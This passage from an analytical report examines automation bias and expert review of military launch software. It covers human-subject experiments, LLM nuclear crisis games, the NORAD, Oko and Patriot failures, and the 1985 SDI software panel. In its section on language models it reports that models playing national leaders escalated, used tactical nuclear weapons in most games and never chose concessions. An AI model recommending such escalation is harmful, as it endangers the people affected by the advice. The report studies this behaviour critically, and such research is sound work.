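Even among the public, most participants who received wrong advice did not switch to it, and the cadets switched less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training, which includes work with AI, may explain the difference, but they say they cannot prove this. The study did not randomly assign people to military education, and the groups also differed in nationality, the year they took the survey and the proportion of women.

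The groups also differed in skill. The task had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The public scored 52 per cent during practice, which suggests that many of them never learned the task. People who are guessing have good reason to follow an algorithm, so some of what the researchers counted as bias may have been sensible. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

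The aversion figure is probably much too high. If it were accurate, it would be a stronger challenge to the simple story, because it would mean that people ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. With five easier rounds per cadet and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 easier trials with AI advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 516. Their total therefore seems to include nearly all of these trials, including many where the cadet's first answer already agreed with the correct suggestion and there was nothing to reject.

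The same way of counting makes the bias figures too low, because participants whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to the wrong answer. If first answers were right as often as in practice, the public would have followed wrong advice in about 35 per cent of the trials where it contradicted them, and the cadets in about 11 per cent. Both groups would still have rejected the wrong advice in most of these trials, but the public's error rate of about a third is high for a system that fires missiles.

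### Trust in a claim about testing

The cadets paid attention to how well tested the source was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the source had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. It made almost no difference whether the source was an algorithm or a human. Among the public, neither factor had a statistically significant effect. (Summary tables in the same paper give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the contrast is more dependable than the exact percentages.)

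Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But they had set the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so the "extensively tested" source was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets were relying on a claim that they could not check and that, in this experiment, had no bearing on accuracy. An officer at a real console must similarly rely on someone else's assurance that the software works, and only people who examined it during development can make that assurance trustworthy. An advisory body could help, but if it endorses a poor system, well-trained operators in particular may trust that system more.

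Real operators may defer more than the participants did. About half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, whereas a working air-defence system may go for months without an obvious error. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The participants also formed their own opinion before they saw the suggestion. A radar operator usually sees an object that the software has already labelled, and so has no earlier opinion to compare with the label.

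The experiment also leaves out one kind of automation bias. Participants could follow a wrong suggestion, but they had no chance to overlook something because the machine gave no alert, which is how an operator would miss a real attack. Better training for operators would not help if standing procedures required them to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues point out that the error would then come from senior levels of the organisation, not from the operator's psychology.

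### Politicians facing an automated threat

The Estonia experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz tested British citizens and MPs, the people a Russian government would use a launch system to frighten, rather than the people who would operate it. Their design can also separate the effect of automation from the effect of making a nuclear threat at all.

All participants first read a version in which President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft and said Russian radar and satellites could detect them, but did not mention nuclear weapons. After answering questions, they read a version with an explicit nuclear threat, and the researchers compared their answers before and after. Members of the public read either the automated threat or the one Putin controlled. MPs read both, in random order, because their sample was too small to split.

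Making the threat explicit had more effect than automating it. In the first public sample, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, and 56 per cent thought so after an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or under Putin's control. Support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Among MPs, average opposition to defying the threat was 2.5 on a seven-point scale after the vague warning, 2.8 after the explicit threat under Putin's control and 3.0 after the automated one.

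The first public sample thought an accidental launch much more likely with an automated system, but MPs put the risk at 28 per cent with automation and 26 per cent without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith in the testing a country would do before deploying such a system. This explanation is a guess, and the MPs were judging a Russian system, not one they had to approve. If it is right, it is worrying for oversight, because officials whose approval is supposed to depend on good testing may assume that the testing has already been done.

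The scenario stated as a fact that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and that the automated system was on. Real governments would find this hard to prove. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that a state would be very unlikely to show anyone the source code, for fear of revealing a weakness. They add that it might bluff to get the benefit of automation without the danger. They call their effects of 9 to 13 percentage points "meaningful but modest". Survey answers also have no real consequences, so an MP who would back down on a questionnaire might decide differently with allies and voters watching.

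### Language models in nuclear crises

Some researchers have replaced the people in these experiments with large language models, the text-generating programs behind AI assistants. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, but these models could still influence the assessments and options that leaders see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an early experiment, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, in which five models acted as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for different countries. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

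In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one and notified only the side whose action had been changed.

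Models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war.

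GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so differences between the scenarios may explain some of the change. Still, a tester who had tried only scenarios without deadlines would have concluded that the model was fairly restrained.

A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave less alarming results. It put 151 written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, varying the wording and the country the model was advising. Every question was asked five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model had to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Each model chose nuclear use in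 less than 2 per cent of its answers and a nuclear threat in between 8 and 22 per cent, depending on the model.

The two sets of results are closer than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, so each game contained about 31 choices. If every choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include it at least once. Small chances of error add up in the same way in launch algorithms. A program that assesses its radar picture once a minute and makes a mistake once in a million assessments will make one about every two years.

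That still leaves a gap between 47 and 95 per cent. Payne's models played to win against an opponent who was also escalating. He calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", with fictional states and victory conditions taken from game theory. Jensen and colleagues asked isolated multiple-choice questions with no opponent and no consequences. Together, the two studies show how strongly the set-up can affect the answer, but neither is a good forecast of what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

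The models' answers on the benchmark also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this variation arose because the researchers chose a setting that leaves some randomness in the output, which a developer could reduce. But consistency would not make the advice good. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

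Recommendations also varied by country. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use. A programmer could find such a difference in the output but would probably need a specialist in nuclear strategy to judge whether it was a fault.

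### How far a game represents a launch system

The language models in these games read a written account of a crisis and chose a policy, whereas launch algorithms usually work from radar or infrared data. Nobody gave the models raw sensor data or measured how often they mistook a false alarm for an attack. The games therefore provide very little evidence about Phalanx, Patriot or missile-warning computers. They are more relevant to software that would recommend a response to a president, such as the manual mode of Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system.

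No officer or official received the models' recommendations in these experiments, so the results do not show how people would respond to them. A model that suggests a nuclear threat in a fifth of its answers is much less dangerous if advisers nearly always reject the suggestion than if they usually pass it on. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* has no human answers to the same questions, so it cannot show whether experts would have been more cautious than the models. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses similar methods to study conflict, warns that such experiments cannot replace expert surveys or experiments with people.

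### Mixed groups and real weapon programmes

Participants in the West Point and British experiments answered alone, whereas an advisory body would work as a group. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a panel from several disciplines finds more faults than a panel of radar engineers. Kahn and colleagues suggest future experiments on teams, but these would test how an organisation's rules affect its members' trust in algorithms.

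Researchers could test mixed panels directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would plant known faults in the code, training data and operator's display of a copy of a launch program. They would then give the copy to groups drawn from one profession and groups drawn from several, all with the same number of members, time and documents, and count how many faults each group found and how many it reported by mistake. To test whether independence also helps, they could vary whether the members worked for the company that wrote the program.

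None of the experiments here tested the effect of an advisory body on a real weapon programme, and a convincing test would be difficult. Such programmes are few, secret and very different from one another, so a ministry could not easily give advisers to a random half of them and compare the results. Accidents would also be too rare to give a reliable rate. A system with a true rate of one false launch every ten years would still have about a 5 per cent chance of running for 30 years without one.

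Researchers would have to measure more frequent events, such as serious faults found before fielding or thresholds changed after advice. Ship defences are the best place to do this because their software needs regular updates. A navy could randomly choose which updates go to outside reviewers, then compare how many faults are later found in reviewed and unreviewed updates, both in testing and at sea.

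## Failures of fielded systems and what outside reviewers found

Until somebody runs such a trial, the closest evidence from real systems comes from investigations of their failures. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the Soviet one of 1983 involved nuclear warning software, which could alert people but not launch weapons. The Patriot shootings of 2003 involved missile defence software that could fire.

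### Test data and a faulty chip at NORAD

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, collects data from satellites and radars and sends warnings to other command posts. In 1979 it used a system called 427M, which came to include 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. On 9 November 1979, a massive Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

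The attack was a simulation that NORAD was using to test the 427M. Output from the test software running on the 427M somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD had run tests on the live system on the assumption that this could not happen, and its commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, calls the usual story that somebody loaded the wrong tape a distortion.

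*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House file, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds, and that a conference of senior officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the display. Even so, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president. Documents that the National Security Archive later published suggest a less reassuring timeline, in which the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an attack was under way.

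The officers could check the warning because some sensors sent data directly to their command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. This qualifies the claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system would almost certainly have reported a real attack. A system that took its data from NORAD's display would have reported one, but a system connected directly to the sensors might not have.

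The next serious alarm came at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States and, 18 seconds later, more. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed a different attack. Within minutes all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern and each post was seeing something different. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off.

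NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The designers assumed that this equipment would always transmit what it received, so no program compared the outgoing messages with the data they were based on, and NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning reappeared, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

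### The NORAD investigations

NORAD and the Pentagon led the diagnosis. Honeywell audited the computers it had supplied. Texas Instruments, Ford Aerospace, a private laboratory and chemists at the Air Force Academy each examined the tarnish on the chip and concluded that it had not caused the failure. Ford Aerospace and NORAD's engineers blamed the chip itself. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

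The immediate corrections did not require knowing exactly why the chip had failed. NORAD removed missile numbers from its line-check messages, added programs to trace each message from input to transmission, and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. NORAD also got a separate $16 million test centre. It had asked for an isolated test computer before the November alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds.

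Outside reviewers had already criticised the 427M. In 1977 an Air Force review group found its management badly fragmented and recommended a single contracting manager, but the responsible Air Force division rejected the idea. In 1978 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reported that the computers lacked the capacity NORAD needed. GAO later wrote that no effective action followed and that the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the simulated attack appeared on its screens.

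The earlier criticisms concerned management, computing capacity and electrical power. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes the false alarms to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. Better management might have led somebody to notice these problems, but the earlier reviewers had not pointed them out, so the false alarms were not simply the result of ignoring experts.

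The reviewers had good access. Senator Hart visited NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre, and his committee's staff went to SAC. GAO's auditors worked mainly at NORAD's headquarters, using its internal documents and GAO's earlier reviews. The reviewers still disagreed about the obsolete computers. Hart and Goldwater blamed cumbersome federal purchasing rules and wanted missile warning exempted from them, while GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused either the delays or the false alarms.

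The reviewers also differed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985) that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, Stanford professor Scott Sagan argued that the same alarms could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. His argument is strong, since the officers were confident partly because they had no other reason to expect an attack.

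Bowsher's testimony also shows that the larger repairs went slowly. The Pentagon had promised new computers by 1987, but by 1985 it did not expect them before 1992. False warnings continued, and NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts could still produce different assessments from the same data, a problem the Air Force had recognised in 1980 but only partly solved. A House committee had recommended quarterly progress reports to Congress, but GAO found no evidence that the Pentagon was sending any.

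### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The Soviet warning system combined ground radars with satellites (Podvig, 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). The satellite part, Oko ("eye"), entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. On 26 September 1983, Oko reported a missile launch from an American base in Montana and then four more. The officer on duty at its control centre near Moscow was Stanislav Petrov, deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, who spent most of his time at work adjusting Oko's software.

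Petrov judged that it was a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he reasoned mainly that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing. However, the radars could not have detected real missiles until some minutes after launch, so at first they could not rule out an attack. Petrov later recalled that 23 minutes passed before he was sure.

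His main reason fits into the threshold calculation. In the earlier invented example, a single report had about a 9 per cent chance of being real. Suppose only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms nearly always show only a few. The probability then falls to about 0.1 per cent. Software that checks only whether each flash looks like a launch leaves this evidence out, and the person who supplies it needs some idea of how a nuclear war would begin.

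A Soviet government commission found, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2018), that the supposed launch site lay on the line between day and night, where clouds reflected sunlight onto the satellites' sensors. The computers misidentified the reflection as a missile's exhaust. The Register (2013) adds that the software should have filtered out such reflections but that its parameters were wrong. The builders therefore knew about the problem but wrongly assumed that their filter had solved it.

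The Soviet Union kept the incident secret, and these accounts come from journalists writing decades later. They agree on the general cause and are good enough to establish it, but they are poor evidence about the review because they leave unclear whether the commission was independent of Oko's builders and how much of the code it saw. The Register does report one of the investigation's findings, that Petrov had not kept his log properly.

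### Patriot and friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot was used to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air-defence role, although batteries could defend themselves against missiles that home in on radar. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas. Eight of the engagements were successful, and the ninth probably was.

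The Patriot system misclassified two friendly aircraft, one as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Patriot batteries shot down both, an American and a British fighter, killing three crew members. In a separate incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

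The task force found that Patriot's radio identification system, which sends a coded question that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, performed very poorly. It also found that batteries received little information from other radars, and that some had weak links even to their own battalion headquarters. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) also lists trust in the system, a form of automation bias, as a contributing factor. The board's public summary does not include the number of seconds the crews had.

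Automatic operation made sense for the heavy missile attacks that the designers expected. In Iraq, however, Patriot faced only nine missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. It fired at a friendly aircraft about once in 20,000 flights, but those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. Software and crew training that are reasonable in a war with many enemy missiles can therefore be dangerous in a war with few.

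The task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004. Its ten members included two retired generals and two people from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and every employer on its membership list did defence work. The Pentagon's acquisition office was one of its sponsors, according to the Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005). At the first meeting, an official from the Army's missile-defence programme office, who was also the task force's government adviser, gave five of the seven briefings. The task force later heard from Army and Air Force investigators, a naval research centre and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer. Its conclusions do not read like a defence of the programme, although the early briefings might have led it to repeat the programme office's errors.

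The panel recommended repairing the identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, sharing more data between air-defence systems and giving operators more control over major actions. Giving operators that control would require new software, displays and training. The full report is classified, and the public summary covers only the panel's advice, so readers cannot tell from it how much of that advice the Army followed.

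### Whether a review before fielding could have found the faults

The table separates what the investigations established from a judgement about what a mixed advisory body might have done. The judgements are speculative.

| Fault | What the record shows | What an advisory body might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Test data on live screens, 1979 | NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer | Pressed for the money, or for a halt to live testing |
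| False missile numbers, 1980 | Earlier reviews had criticised management, capacity and power | Questioned test messages that looked like real warnings |
| Sunlight taken for launches, 1983 | The builders had written a filter for reflections | Asked for tests with the sun at every angle |
| Poor aircraft identification, 2003 | Exercises had already shown the weakness | Pressed for a repair before the next war |
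| Automatic operation amid friendly aircraft, 2003 | The design suited heavy missile attacks | Asked for trials with realistic air traffic |

The armed forces already knew about the problems with the test data and the aircraft identification, but nobody had fixed them. The Patriot task force wrote that it was puzzled why the identification problem "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix". Another group of experts repeating the same warning might have made no difference. A hold point that stopped live testing until NORAD had a separate computer would probably have helped more, as would requiring a named official to respond and explain why the money was not available.

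The case for a mixed body is stronger for the other faults, because each involved a question that someone from another profession might naturally have asked. A specialist in clouds and reflected light could have suggested difficult angles for testing Oko's filter, though the test would have required real satellite data. An air force planner could have told Patriot's designers how crowded the sky would be. The message fault is harder to judge. The danger of sending blank attack warnings all day is obvious once someone points it out, but reviewers would have had to find the fault among 10 million instructions, and those who examined the 427M in 1977 and 1978 had concentrated on other things.

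The Patriot software also needed another review when its surroundings changed. A panel that approved it for heavy missile attacks might have been right, but its approval would have been little guide to how the system would perform in Iraq. Feldman and colleagues describe a similar review on warships with the Aegis air-defence system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors examines the coming mission and prepares settings for semi-automatic and automatic operation, which the captain can then activate. Because the people who will use the weapon do the checking, the review does not protect against errors that the whole crew shares, but it does deal with the problem of new surroundings.

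### What incident records leave out

Three cases from two countries are too few to estimate a failure rate or to show that one kind of reviewer works better than another. The cases that become public are also a selective sample, because governments can hide a false alarm more easily than a crashed aircraft. Even the American record is incomplete. The National Security Archive reported in 2012 that a memo from Brown to Carter had revealed a previously unknown false alert in May 1980.

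The armed forces sometimes lack figures on their own systems' errors. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Only four incidents in 1979 and 1980 went to the next level, a threat assessment conference. These counts show how often the warning process started, but NORAD had kept no records before June 1980 of errors that the computers themselves created. Its spokesmen could only estimate two or three a year.

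Hindsight makes the faults look easier to find than they were. GAO called the November and June alarms preventable, which is true once the fault and its remedy are known. Before the alarms, the message format was one of thousands of design details, and a reviewer could have spent months on others that never caused trouble. In a fair test, reviewers would examine the original design without being told what went wrong.

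The most serious gap in the incident record is that it omits the faults reviewers caught before fielding. Suppose ten systems each had ten dangerous faults, and reviewers found nine in each. Developers would quietly fix those ninety faults before fielding, while the remaining ten might cause accidents and investigations. Someone who studied only the accidents would conclude that review had failed every time. A ministry could reduce the gap by recording every serious fault found in review, who found it and what changed as a result.

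### Reconstructing the part AI played in a strike

Investigators of the NORAD alarms could examine a chip, a message format and a list of the data on each screen. The Patriot task force wrote in its summary, published in January 2005, that there was often too little data to identify the exact causes. In September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, that software that learns from examples may make failures even harder to investigate. Their evidence mostly concerned AI that helps people choose targets, not missile defence or nuclear launch.

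Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, testified that a small change in the input to a statistical system can produce a very different output, according to Military Times. It may also be hard to work out afterwards how a complex system arrived at a particular recommendation. Investigators would therefore need the exact inputs and software version, or they might test something that behaves differently from the system that was used.

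Outsiders may learn little about a strike, as a case in Iran shows. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. American military investigators said that US forces had probably carried out the strike. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon had not published its findings by the time of the hearing.

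This evidence is not enough to count Minab as an AI failure. Software may have recommended the target, people may have chosen it from old information without any AI, or both may have relied on the same outdated record. These explanations call for different remedies, and only the inputs and decisions from that day can show which is correct.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon disclose in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI contributed to each incident, which the law does not specifically require. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, wanted the Pentagon to check after operations whether its AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets correctly. His proposal would produce more useful evidence, because it would count correct identifications as well as mistakes and so give an error rate. But it depends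 on an organisation able to do the checks, and in May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, that funding for its data platform had ended and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

Feldman and colleagues recommended in 2019 that military AI systems keep a record linking inputs to actions or recommendations. The record-keeping rule in the Senate committee's 2026 draft would require some of this for autonomous weapons, but it might not cover software that only suggests targets to a planner. Engineers have to build in the recording before a system is fielded, because nobody can recover inputs that the system never saved.

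## Case histories of expert panels that advised armed forces

Advisory panels can see a launch system before its builders settle the design, so their histories are better evidence than accident investigations of what expert advice changes before a weapon enters service. A panel's effect on written principles should be judged separately from its effect on weapons, because a ministry can adopt every principle a panel proposes without changing any code. The closest precedent for advice on a launch algorithm is a 1985 American missile-defence panel, which dealt with the software itself.

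### The 1985 panel on missile-defence software

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", studied networks of satellites and ground-based rockets that would shoot down Soviet missiles. A missile's engines burn for a few minutes. It then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last chance to hit them may last only 40 seconds. Software would have to detect the launches, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had hit. Engineers called this job battle management. The software would be a very large launch algorithm, although it would fire interceptors rather than nuclear missiles.

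The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office in charge of the program, asked nine scientists to advise it on computing at $1,000 a day, the New York Times reported (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*). Eight of them produced the final report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). Four of the eight worked at universities, two at the Office of Naval Research and one at the electronics company ESL. The eighth was a retired Air Force general, then vice-president of a private firm. Their employers were more varied than those of the Patriot task force, but nearly all the members came from technical fields.

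The panel wrote that many questions of strategy and doctrine were beyond its expertise, including how far the design should allow for attacks on the defence system itself. It still recommended a design partly because that design would better survive such attacks.

SDIO asked the panel to "devise an appropriate computational/communication response" to the battle-management problem and to recommend a research programme. The wording assumed that a response existed. David Parnas, the ninth member, similarly recalled in *SDI* (Parnas, 1988) a request for advice on research that would solve the computing problems of space-based defence. Members could have replied that nobody could solve these problems, but only by rejecting the question.

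The panel met for 17 days that summer and questioned SDIO managers, contractors and outside software experts. Between meetings, members visited contractors and ran small simulations. The panel's group discussions were all unclassified, so SDIO could release the whole report. This also means the discussions cannot have drawn on secret intelligence about Soviet countermeasures.

### Parnas's reasons for resigning

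Parnas resigned from the panel on 28 June 1985, after attending its first meeting. He was a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, held secret clearances and had helped to develop the battle software for the Navy's A-7 aircraft. He said he did not object to weapons development in general. He sent SDIO eight short essays with his resignation letter and later published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

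His argument begins with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A slightly heavier load on a bridge produces slightly more bending, so engineers who have tested a few loads can trust their estimates for the loads in between. They can't estimate a program's behavior this way, because one changed value can send it down a different path, and a large program has far too many paths to test them all.

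Programmers make software reliable largely by fixing it after people have started using it. Parnas described programmers who flew by helicopter to Navy ships to change programs, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam and had debugging notes on their walls. An SDI system would have no such period of correction, because it might be used for real only once, in an attack that might be over in 30 minutes.

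No one could test the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) system realistically beforehand. Its software would have to recognise missiles and decoys whose behaviour the Soviet Union could change on the day of an attack. A test attack would contain the designers' guesses about that behaviour, so a program built on the same guesses would pass. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails in fewer than one attack in a hundred, testers need about 300 realistic trials without a failure. SDI's testers could not have run even one trial that they knew to be realistic.

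Parnas also objected to the idea that the system could keep working after losing some of its parts. He had seen software do this only when programmers knew the likely failures from experience, the parts failed independently, there was spare computing power and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack. Enemy action would determine which computers and communication links still worked, and nobody could calculate the heaviest load in advance.

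He concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, though he did not claim that it was certain to fail. His conclusion matters for any launch algorithm, because a government cannot sensibly plan around a system if it cannot tell whether the system works.

Commander James Offutt, the SDIO official who received the letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable. He added that the panel's purpose was to explore new ones, and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. *Computing for SDI*, an informal draft from July 1985, objects that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex program. That is a fair point against the word "impossible", but it does not answer the main objection. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification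 describes the attack an enemy will choose.

### The Eastport report's answer

The remaining eight members concluded that computers and software for missile defence were within reach of technology "that could be developed within the next several years". They agreed with much of Parnas's argument, although this conclusion alone seems to contradict him. They wrote that software of this size would inevitably contain errors and could never be tested at full scale short of a war. They did not expect artificial intelligence, automatic programming or mathematical proof to be enough.

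The panel also rejected the designs that contractors had shown it. In ten studies, contractors had proposed architectures, or overall plans for what the sensors, weapons and computers would do and how they would communicate. The panel reviewed several and judged that they required software too sophisticated to test adequately. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first, then treated battle management as an addition that would cost less than 5 per cent of the total and could not affect the design.

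The contractors' shared mistake came from an earlier government study led by James Fletcher. The study described a system in which every sensor and weapon had all the information relevant to it, including a central file of every object in flight. Fletcher's group warned that this was an idealised example and not a design manual. It also warned against designing the weapons first and adding the software later. According to the Eastport Study Group, the contractors copied the example far more closely than Fletcher's group had intended, and ignored the warning. They apparently relied on the example because SDIO had not given them a clear statement of what the armed forces needed.

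The panel recommended a decentralised architecture in place of the central file. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Satellites a few hundred kilometres apart would form a "battle group", whose membership would change as they moved along their orbits.
2. Sensors within the group would combine their measurements, perhaps every hundredth of a second, to track nearby missiles.
3. Weapons would choose their own targets from this local information.
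4. The group would send a short summary upwards, where commanders would receive a picture of the whole attack about once a second.
5. Authority to fire would come down the same chain.

Weapons could choose their missiles independently because distant events hardly affect a single weapon. A satellite weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers only about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. The disadvantage was that two weapons might shoot at the same missile while another missile got through. In the panel's preliminary simulations, independent weapons needed about 20 per cent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones. The panel thought the extra shots were worth accepting and warned SDIO against saving on weapons by writing cleverer software, which could leave the United States with a cheaper system that "simply does not work".

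The panel also gave advice on the decision to fire. It suggested that programs attach a margin of error to important figures. A report of 600 launches, give or take 400, would suggest that the sensors disagreed, whereas 600, give or take 4, could come only from several assessments in close agreement and would be a much better reason to activate the defence. This directly addresses the problem of false alarms, although sensors that share an error can also agree closely. The panel wanted the code that released weapons to be as simple as possible, with extra checks while it ran and, where feasible, a mathematical proof that it was correct.

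The panel wanted to keep human control over each battle group and pointed out that commanders could arm some groups and not others. It also thought that a purely defensive force might need less human control than nuclear missiles, which are far more destructive. But it expected SDI's sensors to serve offensive forces as well, at least in the early years. A fault in the sensors' software could then have affected decisions about offensive forces, where an error would do much more harm.

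### Testing the whole by testing its parts

The panel answered Parnas on testing by saying that engineers could test one battle group at a time and infer how the full system would perform. It compared this with nuclear missiles, where planners who see 16 hits in 20 tests assume that about 80 per cent of the missiles would hit their targets in a war, since one missile's failure does not generally cause another's.

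The inference depends on whether battle groups fail independently. Suppose there are 100 groups and tests show that each works 80 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, between 68 and 92 of them will almost certainly work in an attack. If they all run software with the same flaw, there may be an 80 per cent chance that all 100 work and a 20 per cent chance that none does. In both cases, tests of a single group would show that it works 80 per cent of the time, and an average of 80 groups would work.

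The panel recommended that different companies build different groups, expecting that errors in one system would then be unlikely to recur in another. Knight and Leveson's launch-interceptor experiment gives reason to doubt this. The panel itself asked SDIO to investigate how often programmers make the same errors, and said a high rate would count against relying on several versions.

Its advice on simulation has a similar weakness. The panel wanted several simulators, run by different organisations and checked by independent groups, including academics, so that comparing the results would reveal mistakes. It also wanted "red teams" to invent attacks the designers had not expected. But it recommended that all the simulators use the same models of weapons and sensors so that they would give similar results. If the shared model of a Soviet decoy was wrong, every simulator would contain the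 same error, and comparing their results would not reveal it.

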